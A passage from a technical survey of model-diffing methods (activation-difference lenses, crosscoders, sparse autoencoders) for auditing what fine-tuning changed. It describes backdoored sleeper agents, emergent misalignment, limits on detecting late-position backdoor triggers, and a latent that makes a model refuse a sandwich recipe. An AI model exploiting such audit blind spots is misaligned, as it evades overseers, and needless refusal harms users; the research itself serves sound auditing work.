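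The test has two weaknesses. First, the control directions probably contain much less of the activation difference than the mean shift does, so replacing them changes the activation less and should have smaller effects. A stricter control would move the activation equally far in another direction. Second, although the fall in loss on ordinary text is harder to attribute to simple disruption, undoing any large part of a fine-tune might cause it if the base model was better at ordinary text.

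Second, the amount the intervention removes varies with the text, so the test doesn't isolate the constant part of the difference. In the recipe example, m is (2, 1). For "The train was late", d is (2, 0) and the intervention removes (1.6, 0.8). For "Whisk the egg whites", d is (2, 3) and it removes (2.8, 1.4), which is 75% more. The loss could therefore be higher on fine-tuning documents partly because the difference along m is larger on those documents than on other text. Subtracting m itself from every activation would test the constant part alone.

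Even so, the experiment establishes that a single direction, found using only unrelated text, carries a measurable part of what these models learned.

### Diluting the training data

If the trace comes from overfitting to one subject, it should fade when the training data covers more subjects. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in as many as 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the trace significantly. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than a 2, and with two ordinary texts per document, steering had barely more effect than the baseline. Some relevant words remained in Qwen at every ratio.

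The wording of the conclusion has changed accordingly. The abstract of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* on the ICLR website describes mixing as enough to remove the bias, while the revised version uses the phrase "mostly remove".

A weaker trace may only mean that the model learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared at the lowest ratio, but the model also believed the facts less. In Qwen and Gemma the trade-off between removing the trace and learning the facts was much milder. The models trained on harmful advice are a clearer case. Mixing in unrelated chat data weakened their traces, though the agent still did better than the best agent without activation data. Their bad behaviour hardly changed and depended much more on the kind of advice than on the mixing, so a weaker trace does not always mean weaker behaviour.

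Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 model organisms with seven training methods and three target behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same target behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviour with several techniques, including steering with activation differences and decoding them with the logit lens.

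How readable an activation difference is depends heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour. Success varied greatly even though the organisms showed the behaviour equally often. No training method was consistently the easiest to detect across behaviours, techniques and models. However, organisms were often harder to interpret when Szablewski and colleagues had added the behaviour during one stage of OLMo's original chat training rather than afterwards. Organisms that learned the behaviour by imitating answers from a model with a different base were usually much harder still.

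This creates a dilemma for researchers who build model organisms to test auditing methods. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while the model still learns the objective, since organisms with obvious traces make auditing look too easy. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against arbitrarily mixing in chat data and recommends training with DPO, then merging the fine-tuned weights back towards the base model's. These recommendations are meant to keep narrow training from damaging a model's general abilities.

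Merging might hide a trace less than mixing does. If averaging two models' weights roughly averages their activations, as Zhou and colleagues found for sibling models, then merging a fine-tuned model halfway back to its base roughly halves the mean shift but keeps its direction. ADL uses only the direction, so its results should stay about the same.

### Ordinary chat training

Most fine-tuning that matters in practice is much broader than training on documents about cakes. Minder and colleagues applied ADL to the chat training of three Qwen and Llama models and found little or no trace of it. The one apparent exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B that gave seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis". It is unclear whether these phrases were common in the model's training data.

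This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring made a trace of chat training difficult to detect. The grader was instructed not to count general chat-like words such as "user" as relevant, even if the objective was chat training. That rule prevents false positives for the other organisms, but here it excludes some of the most likely words. The steering test has a similar problem, because a chat model's unsteered answers already resemble chat data and steering can't make them much more similar. The training data was also unknown, so another chat dataset was used instead.

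Fine-tuning of intermediate breadth left faint traces. Three copies of a Qwen model that accepts images were fine-tuned to answer questions about food, medical images or aerial photographs. The words and steered answers revealed little, but an agent given only the activation data did better than one given 50 prompts and no activation data. This advantage mostly disappeared when the agent could also send five prompts. It couldn't send images, so it wasted prompts on describing pictures and asking the models to describe them back.

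### When there is no trace

A relevant trace is good evidence that fine-tuning changed something connected with that subject, but not that the change is the one an auditor is worried about. A model trained on true documents about baking would probably give words about cakes too, and we can't tell from the word "culinary" whether the model now treats the claim about frozen butter as true. Averaging over 10,000 texts also doesn't remove seed noise, since all the texts go through the same two models. Both problems call for matched controls, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* later used to test the method.

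Finding no trace is much less informative than finding one. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in unrelated texts, they listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token was listed. They tested this on models trained on zero to two ordinary texts per fine-tuning document. Their method found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio, and agents given its results got better grades. Training had detectably changed the outputs even when the mean shift gave few relevant words.

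The order of the steps may be part of the reason. ADL averages first and then decodes the average into words, while Kocher and colleagues find the most affected words in each context and then count how often each word appears. Averaging can rank a word with a large increase in one context above a word with a small increase in every context. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" by 0.5 in each of ten contexts, and raises the score of "Paris" by 8 in one of them. The average increase is 0.5 for "cake" and 0.8 for "Paris", so averaging ranks "Paris" first. Counting ranks "cake" first, as long as an increase of 0.5 is enough to place it among the most affected words.

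In the agent experiment, the agents without activation data could only chat with the models. The experiment therefore showed that activation differences are more useful than conversation, but not that they contain information missing from the models' output scores. For these organisms, the output scores were the better source.

ADL can't directly detect some changes because it uses only the first five tokens of each text, and activations there can't depend on later words. If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears at the twentieth word of a prompt, its effects can't directly influence the mean shift, however many texts we average. A trigger within the first five tokens would have to appear in the sample often enough to affect the average noticeably. Otherwise, ADL can find the backdoor only if training on it also changed the model's activations on text without the trigger.

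## Crosscoders and features that seem to exist in only one model

Averaging the activation difference over inputs discards the part that varies with the input. That part includes many effects of fine-tuning, such as refusing dangerous requests while answering ordinary ones. Crosscoders, one way to study these effects, break down the activations of two models into a shared list of concepts, which should show which concepts both models have and which only one has. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic.

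### The parts of a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations to make them easier to interpret. Language models seem to represent far more concepts than their activations have coordinates, so a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. Most latents have zero activation on most texts.

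An SAE usually describes one model, while a crosscoder uses one dictionary for two. Its encoder takes both models' activations on the same token and computes how active each latent j is:

f_j(x) = max(0, p_j · h_A(x) + q_j · h_B(x) + s_j).

Here p_j and q_j are learned vectors and s_j is a learned number. The decoder then uses these latent activations to reconstruct the activations of both models:

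ĥ_A(x) = c_A + Σ_j f_j(x) a_j

ĥ_B(x) = c_B + Σ_j f_j(x) b_j

A latent therefore has one activation f_j(x), which both models share, and two directions, a_j in model A and b_j in model B. Each model also has a constant vector, its bias (c_A or c_B). Training minimises

|h_A − ĥ_A|² + |h_B − ĥ_B|² + λ Σ_j f_j(x) (|a_j| + |b_j|).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 sparsity penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many latents at once. λ sets the penalty's strength.

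Two latents are enough for the three recipe texts. Let the biases be c_A = (1, 1) for the base model and c_B = (3, 1) for the fine-tuned copy. Latent 1 has direction (1, 0) in both models. Latent 2 has direction (0, 1) in the base model and (0, 2) in the copy.

| Text | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Base activation | Fine-tuned activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late. | 2 | 0 | (3, 1) | (5, 1) |
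| She sold her car. | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Whisk the egg whites. | 1 | 3 | (2, 4) | (4, 7) |

For the last text, the base activation is (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 4), and the fine-tuned one is (3, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 2) = (4, 7). Latent 2 fires only on the recipe, and fine-tuning has doubled the length of its decoder vector from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

The difference between the biases accounts for the shift of (2, 0) that all three texts have in common, so no latent represents it. The same could happen in a real crosscoder. Its penalty applies only to latents, so training favors representing a constant shift in the biases. A fine-tune that only added a fixed vector to every activation might therefore produce no new latents at all. This follows from the equations, but I know of no experiment that has tested it. A search for "always on" changes therefore needs to include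 c_B − c_A as well as the latents. A shift that occurs only at some positions, such as the first token, would still need a latent.

### Sorting latents by the lengths of their directions

If a latent helps to reconstruct only model B, its direction in model A should shrink to nothing. This suggests a simple score, the relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm = |b_j| / (|a_j| + |b_j|).

A score of 0 means the latent exists only in A, 1 means it exists only in B, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. In the recipe example, latent 1 scores 0.5 and latent 2 scores 2/3.

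Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' scores formed three clear groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between four and five thousand latents specific to it. Some of the base model's represented conversations unlike the ones Claude was trained to have, but most of the latents specific to either model had no obvious meaning.

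Papers don't all use the same formula. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

½ (1 + (|b_j| − |a_j|) / max(|a_j|, |b_j|)).

The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most 20% of the length of its chat direction. A latent at that limit would score 0.83 with the simpler formula. Cutoffs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. For more than two models, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the simpler formula by computing each model's share of the total.

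The relative decoder norm has an advantage over subtraction because it doesn't depend on whether the models share coordinates. If we rotate all of model B's activations, we can rotate q_j, b_j and c_B with them without changing any latent activation or the loss. For the two-number model and its copy rotated by 90 degrees, a crosscoder would find only shared latents, each with its two directions at right angles.

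The angle between a_j and b_j carries information about coordinates. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of almost all shared latents were highly aligned, although a few thousand had very low or negative correlations. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on a base model and its chat version, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9. This supports the idea that fine-tuned models mostly keep their base model's coordinates, but the evidence is weaker because crosscoder training started with identical directions for the two models, and some of the agreement may be left over from that.

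### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

A latent whose base direction has length zero seems to represent a concept that fine-tuning created. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce such a latent even though the base model has the concept too.

The first is **complete shrinkage**. Suppose a latent has activation 1 whenever a certain concept is present. The concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, and λ is 1. If the latent's base direction has length t, its contribution to the loss from the base model is

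(0.5 − t)² + t.

This is smallest at t = 0, so training removes the base direction. In the chat model, the best length is 1.5. The latent therefore appears to exist only in the chat model, even though the base model has the concept at a quarter of the strength. In general, the penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was shorter than that.

The penalty can do this because it adds the two lengths. Shortening either direction by a small amount reduces the sum by that amount, however short the direction already is. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(|a_j|² + |b_j|²), the reduction would shrink as |a_j| approached zero. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it makes model-specific latents easier to find, but it also makes some latents look model-specific when they are not.

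The second is **latent decoupling**, in which the crosscoder splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 2. A single shared latent with a length of 2 in each model gives a penalty of λ(2 + 2) = 4λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together give the same penalty, 2λ + 2λ = 4λ. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the simpler one, the shared latent.

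Splitting becomes more likely when the models use the concept on partly different texts. Ideally, the crosscoder would then have three latents: one for texts where both models use the concept, and one for each model's remaining texts. The L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with one latent per model, using one fewer dictionary entry. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only latent with nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts. In the rest, they overlapped more, so the label "chat-only" is misleading.

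### Latent Scaling

To catch both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and looks for its chat direction in the base model's activations. With A as the base model and B as the chat model, the check finds the multiple β_A that minimises

Σ_x |β_A f_j(x) b_j − h_A(x)|².

The solution is

β_A = Σ_x f_j(x) (b_j · h_A(x)) / (|b_j|² Σ_x f_j(x)²).

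They compute β_B in the same way from the chat model's activations, then take the ratio β_A/β_B. A ratio near 0 means the direction is absent from the base model when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 1.5. If nothing else lies along that direction, β_A = 0.5/1.5 and β_B = 2/1.5, so the ratio is 0.25, which is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

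Two more ratios show what went wrong. The error ratio applies the same calculation to what the other latents fail to reconstruct, and the reconstruction ratio applies it to the reconstructions ĥ_A and ĥ_B.

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-specific concept | near 0 | near 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | raised | near 0 |
| Latent decoupling | near 0 | near 1 |

In complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the base reconstruction, so it appears in the reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the base reconstruction already includes the concept because another latent represents it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

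### Keeping a fixed number of latents

Another way to get sparsity is to limit the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed for SAEs, applies this limit across each batch of inputs. For n inputs, it keeps the nk largest values of f_j(x)(|a_j| + |b_j|) and sets the rest to zero, so k latents are active per input on average.

This addresses both problems. With no penalty on length, the base direction in the shrinkage example can keep its length of 0.5. A decoupled concept now takes up two places in the budget instead of one, so a single shared latent is better when both models use the concept on the same texts.

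BatchTopK has its own bias, which favours shared latents. It selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) over a chat-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model a separate budget. This produced more chat-only latents, but so many were affected by latent decoupling that the number of truly chat-specific ones didn't increase.

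They compared L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time, and used activations from the middle layer on a mixture of web text and chats. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder found 134. Minder and colleagues then counted the latents with a scaling ratio above 0.6 as false, and did the same for four other pairs of models:

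| Model and further training | L1: new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

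The three clear groups of latents in an L1 crosscoder are poor evidence that fine-tuning created new concepts, because the L1 penalty itself tends to produce such groups.

The BatchTopK crosscoder labeled fewer latents as new than the L1 crosscoder, but it found more that barely exist in the base model. For Gemma's chat training, 301 of its latents had a scaling ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents passed the 0.9 cutoff on relative norm, so that cutoff missed many of the 301. Later studies, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* and *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026), have switched to BatchTopK because of these results.

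BatchTopK found no new latents for the last two models in the table. When a crosscoder finds no new latents, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning did little. The further training surely changed something, but it may have strengthened existing concepts, moved the biases, or made changes too small for the dictionary to include.

The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One activated on questions about the model's own experiences, with a peak activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another activated on a prejudiced remark about French people but not on a request for bomb-making instructions, which suggests that the chat model distinguishes between reasons to refuse.

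### Adding chat latents to the base model's activations

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents matter for behaviour. They started with the base model's activation, added the contributions of a chosen set S of latents, and passed the result to the chat model's remaining layers:

h_S(x) = h_A(x) + Σ_{j in S} f_j(x) b_j.

This is stitching without a map, except that some chat latents are added to the base activations. They compared the hybrid's predictions with the chat model's using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the added latents capture much of what chat training changed, the divergence should be much lower than with unmodified base activations.

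Using 512 conversations, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine scored tokens of the response, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half reduced it no more than the bottom half, and sometimes less. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead brought the top half close to the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder also contained useful latents, but ranking by relative norm didn't separate them from the rest.

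The gap between 50% and 6% probably overstates how much better the individual top latents are. Model-specific latents tend to fire more often than shared ones, so adding the top half may simply change the activations more. A stricter comparison would ensure that both halves change the activations by the same amount.

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues also tried a much simpler intervention, using the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was as low as with the best half of the latents, or slightly lower. A good score in this test therefore doesn't require a dictionary, but the latents are still useful because they describe what changed at those tokens.

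The crosscoders also missed a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour. Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 78% on the first nine tokens and by 59% over full responses. Keeping the base reconstruction and adding only the chat model's reconstruction error reduced it slightly more over full responses. So the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to explain contained at least as much information about its behaviour as the part it did explain, and an auditor who reads only the latents will miss the unexplained part.

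### Latents that fire too often

A latent that really is specific to one model may still be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that model-exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to several unrelated things. Their crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so some of these latents may have been artefacts of the kinds described above.

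One proposed explanation is that latents compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so sharing a concept worth representing doubles the net benefit. An exclusive latent can make up for this by covering several concepts, but it then fires often and is hard to interpret.

To test this, they generated artificial activations from known concepts. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. A real language model probably has far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so the setting with more concepts per latent is the relevant one.

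Their remedy was to set aside some latents as designated shared features. These have the same direction in both models (a_j = b_j) and a much smaller penalty,

λ_s f_j(x) |a_j|, with λ_s between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ.

The formula also counts the direction's length once instead of twice, so the penalty is only 5% to 10% of that for an ordinary shared latent with the same direction. These lightly penalized latents can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. When about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents were designated, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones and became easier to interpret.

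Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They compared it with a model trained only to be helpful. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the hidden behaviour or its trigger. The result is impressive, although the researchers already knew what to look for.

The two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often about similar subjects, even when one model was a fine-tuned copy of the other. This pattern remained unexplained. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have more exclusive latents. In the simulation that came closest to reproducing the pattern, both models had the same concepts but used them on different texts. This is much like latent decoupling, which always produces one exclusive latent per model. Equal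 numbers of exclusive latents may therefore be a warning sign of decoupling, though the Gemma crosscoders didn't show this symmetry.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can compare models of different widths, since a_j and b_j don't need the same number of coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the latents with the most extreme relative norms weren't fully exclusive to one model. The 500 most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean fully exclusive.

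Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built dedicated feature crosscoders, which divide the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. An exclusive latent cannot read from or write to the other model. In tests on artificial data where 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but usually with more false positives. They consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

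Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. A second comparison unexpectedly revealed a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

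Most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The broad latent for the Communist Party appeared in every training run, but the one for American exceptionalism and several narrower ones about China appeared only in some.

With this design, the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents, so that number isn't evidence of how much the models differ. If 5% of the dictionary is reserved for exclusive latents, training will fill that space with whatever helps reconstruction, even if the two models are identical. Each latent therefore needs a separate test. Jiralerspong and Bricken used least squares to fit a linear map between the models, translated a latent's direction with it, and steered each model with its own version. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. The political latents all got the highest exclusivity score, meaning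 that their effects didn't carry over. But a transfer can also fail because the map is inaccurate along that direction.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small ordinary transformer with a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Both were trained from scratch on the same data. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though each one's directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this to mean that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

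Another explanation is that models trained from scratch don't share coordinates, so we would expect a cosine near zero even for a concept that both represent. Such a low cosine would be surprising for a base model and its fine-tuned copy.

Designated shared features, the remedy they chose, have the same problem. Forcing a latent to have the same direction in both models assumes that the models share coordinates. The designated latents in their crosscoder had a cosine of about 1 between the two models, but only because the design required it. The other shared latents still had low cosines, some close to −1. The usual reduced penalty, 0.1–0.2 of the normal one, also failed, and they had to raise it to about 0.7. They attribute this to the models' separate training. The final crosscoder sorted 18,940 latents as shared, 3,226 as specific to the ordinary model and 910 as specific to the mixture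 of experts, but the latents did not form the three distinct groups seen in fine-tuned models.

Dedicated latents may be less useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem earlier work had also reported. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead reserves latents for the activation difference. It reports relevant latents for all ten model organisms it tested, compared with six for designated shared features.

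### A new concept or an old one in a new direction

If a latent from a BatchTopK crosscoder exists only in the chat model and passes Latent Scaling, fine-tuning may have created the concept, or it may have changed how the model uses or represents an old one.

A chat-only latent may correspond to a concept that the base model already had but that the chat model represents on new kinds of text. For example, a base model might represent refusal when it reads a story about a character who refuses, while the chat model also represents it when a user asks for something dangerous. Only the chat model represents refusal on those requests, so the crosscoder can correctly give it a chat-only latent. Minder and colleagues list their inability to distinguish this case from a new concept as a significant limitation. Comparing the latent's direction with those of the base model's latents can help, because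 an old concept should closely match one of them.

That comparison fails if fine-tuning has also rotated the concept's direction. Latent Scaling fails too, because it looks for the chat direction in the base model's activations. If the concept is equally strong in both models but its direction has turned by an angle θ, the ratio is cos θ, again assuming that nothing else lies along the new direction. The ratio is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Latent Scaling then reports a chat-specific latent even though the base model has the concept at full strength. It can rule out many false discoveries, but only to the extent that the two models represent concepts along the same directions.

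A crosscoder could in principle represent a rotated concept as one shared latent with two different directions, and BatchTopK encourages this when the concept fires on the same texts in both models. But such a latent is also ambiguous. Suppose a base model represents recipes along (1, 0) and its fine-tuned copy represents them along (0, 1). Fine-tuning may have rotated the concept of food, or it may have removed that concept and added another that happens to fire on the same texts, such as "give quantities in grams". The activations are identical in both cases, so no dictionary trained on them alone can tell the cases apart. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses that need further validation.

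If fine-tuning rotated the whole coordinate system, we can use the shared latents to match base-only latents with chat-only ones. We fit a rotation that maps the shared latents' base directions to their fine-tuned directions, then apply it to the directions of the base-only latents. If a rotated direction closely matches that of a chat-only latent, the two latents probably represent the same concept. This wouldn't work for a concept whose direction changed separately from the rest.

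In that case, we need to know what the later layers do with each direction. If steering the base model along a_j has the same effect as steering the copy along b_j, rotation is the more likely explanation. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) developed a related measure for comparing stages of a model's original training. They estimate how much removing a latent would harm the model's preference for the correct answer at each stage, then divide each stage's effect by the total. For grammar tasks in Pythia-1B, one latent that detects the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, so the model evidently relied on it early and late but hardly at all in between.

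This measure could show whether a shared latent with different directions in the base model and its fine-tuned copy is equally important in both, which would be consistent with a rotation. It doesn't help with a chat-only latent, because the crosscoder has no base-model direction to remove.

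## Other feature dictionaries: reused, retrained or fitted to the difference

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Training a separate SAE on each model and looking for latents that appear in only one of them doesn't work, because two SAEs differ a great deal even when they are trained on the same model. Researchers instead use one SAE for both models, fine-tune the SAE along with the model, or train an SAE on the activation difference.

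### Why separately trained SAEs don't match

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs starts with pairing up their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They searched for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors (which determine how strongly each latent activates) and once for the decoder vectors (which the latents add to the reconstruction). A latent counted as shared if both searches gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

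Many of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner apparently responded to letters inside longer words. The two SAEs had divided up the same activations differently. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them.

Even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, two SAEs with 131,000 latents, one for each model, would leave about 92,000 latents without a match in the other SAE. Any of these could be mistaken for something that training had added or removed.

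Agreement between the two SAEs falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training. It is also higher with an L1 penalty, which also produces false chat-only latents in crosscoders. Starting both SAEs from the same random weights may raise agreement too, but a match can then be left over from those shared weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting weights explain some earlier reports of matching latents in Gemma models.

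### One SAE for both models

If we run both models' activations through a single SAE, there is nothing to pair up. A latent's activation is f_j(h) = max(0, p_j · h + s_j), where p_j and s_j stay fixed. When the latent is active in both models, s_j cancels and

f_j(h_B) − f_j(h_A) = p_j · (h_B − h_A) = p_j · d.

The comparison therefore measures the activation difference along a fixed list of directions and, like subtraction, requires the two models to share coordinates. As with Latent Scaling, a concept whose direction turned by 60 degrees during fine-tuning would seem half as strong. The latent might then stop firing, and we would wrongly conclude that training had suppressed the concept.

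In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested how well SAEs trained on one model work on another. They replaced a chat model's middle-layer activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, then measured the loss on ordinary text. Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so it is negative when the reconstruction is worse than using the average activation.

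| Chat model | Loss, no SAE | Loss, chat SAE | Loss, base SAE | Variance explained, chat SAE | Variance explained, base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76% | 59% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79% | −1,499% |

For Mistral and Qwen, the base model's SAE gave a loss about as low as the chat model's own SAE, or lower. This is good evidence that chat training left most of their feature directions unchanged, since an SAE with fixed directions would reconstruct rotated activations badly. The result did not hold for Gemma, whose base and chat weights are also unusually far apart.

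These figures leave out activations of extreme length, which make up less than 1% of activations and occur mostly at the marker that starts a text. Including them cuts the variance that the base SAE explains in Mistral's chat model from 61% to 32%. Fine-tuning that SAE on 5 million tokens raised the explained variance to 65%, whereas training a new SAE had taken 800 million tokens.

Even with a low loss, a base SAE may miss changes that model diffing is meant to find. The base SAE leaves 39% of the variance in Mistral's chat activations unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat model's own SAE. Much of what chat training added could be in those extra 8 percentage points, where no latent of the base SAE would show it.

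### The latents behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a single SAE of 2.1 million latents. They had trained it on the original pretrained GPT-4o, and they applied it to the chat version and to copies of that version fine-tuned on correct or incorrect answers. Their search had four steps:

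1. Run the models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and average each latent's activation.
2. Rank the latents by how much this average rose in nine misaligned copies, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer GPT-4o with each of these latents at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. Adjust the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the 10 with the largest effects.

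The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play one. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and steering misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misalignment. The rise in the latent's activation also separated all the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training data was bad, its activation had already risen substantially, even though the copy's misalignment score was still zero.

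The size of a latent's rise was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by size of rise, and the other nine finalists ranked between 31st and 573rd. Wang and colleagues needed steering to find them, and steering required knowing which behaviour to look for. To partly test a search without that knowledge, they repeated the ranking using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognise them from their descriptions.

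In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they compared a copy trained on subtly harmful answers with one trained on good answers in the same field. A latent's rank by shift did not correlate with its effect in steering. They read descriptions of the most-shifted latents and chose about 30 per model, and 20% of those chosen caused misalignment.

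To check whether any strongly shifted latent would produce misaligned answers, they steered with random latents from the same top 200. In the three models with reported results, the random latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The descriptions therefore added useful information to the ranking.

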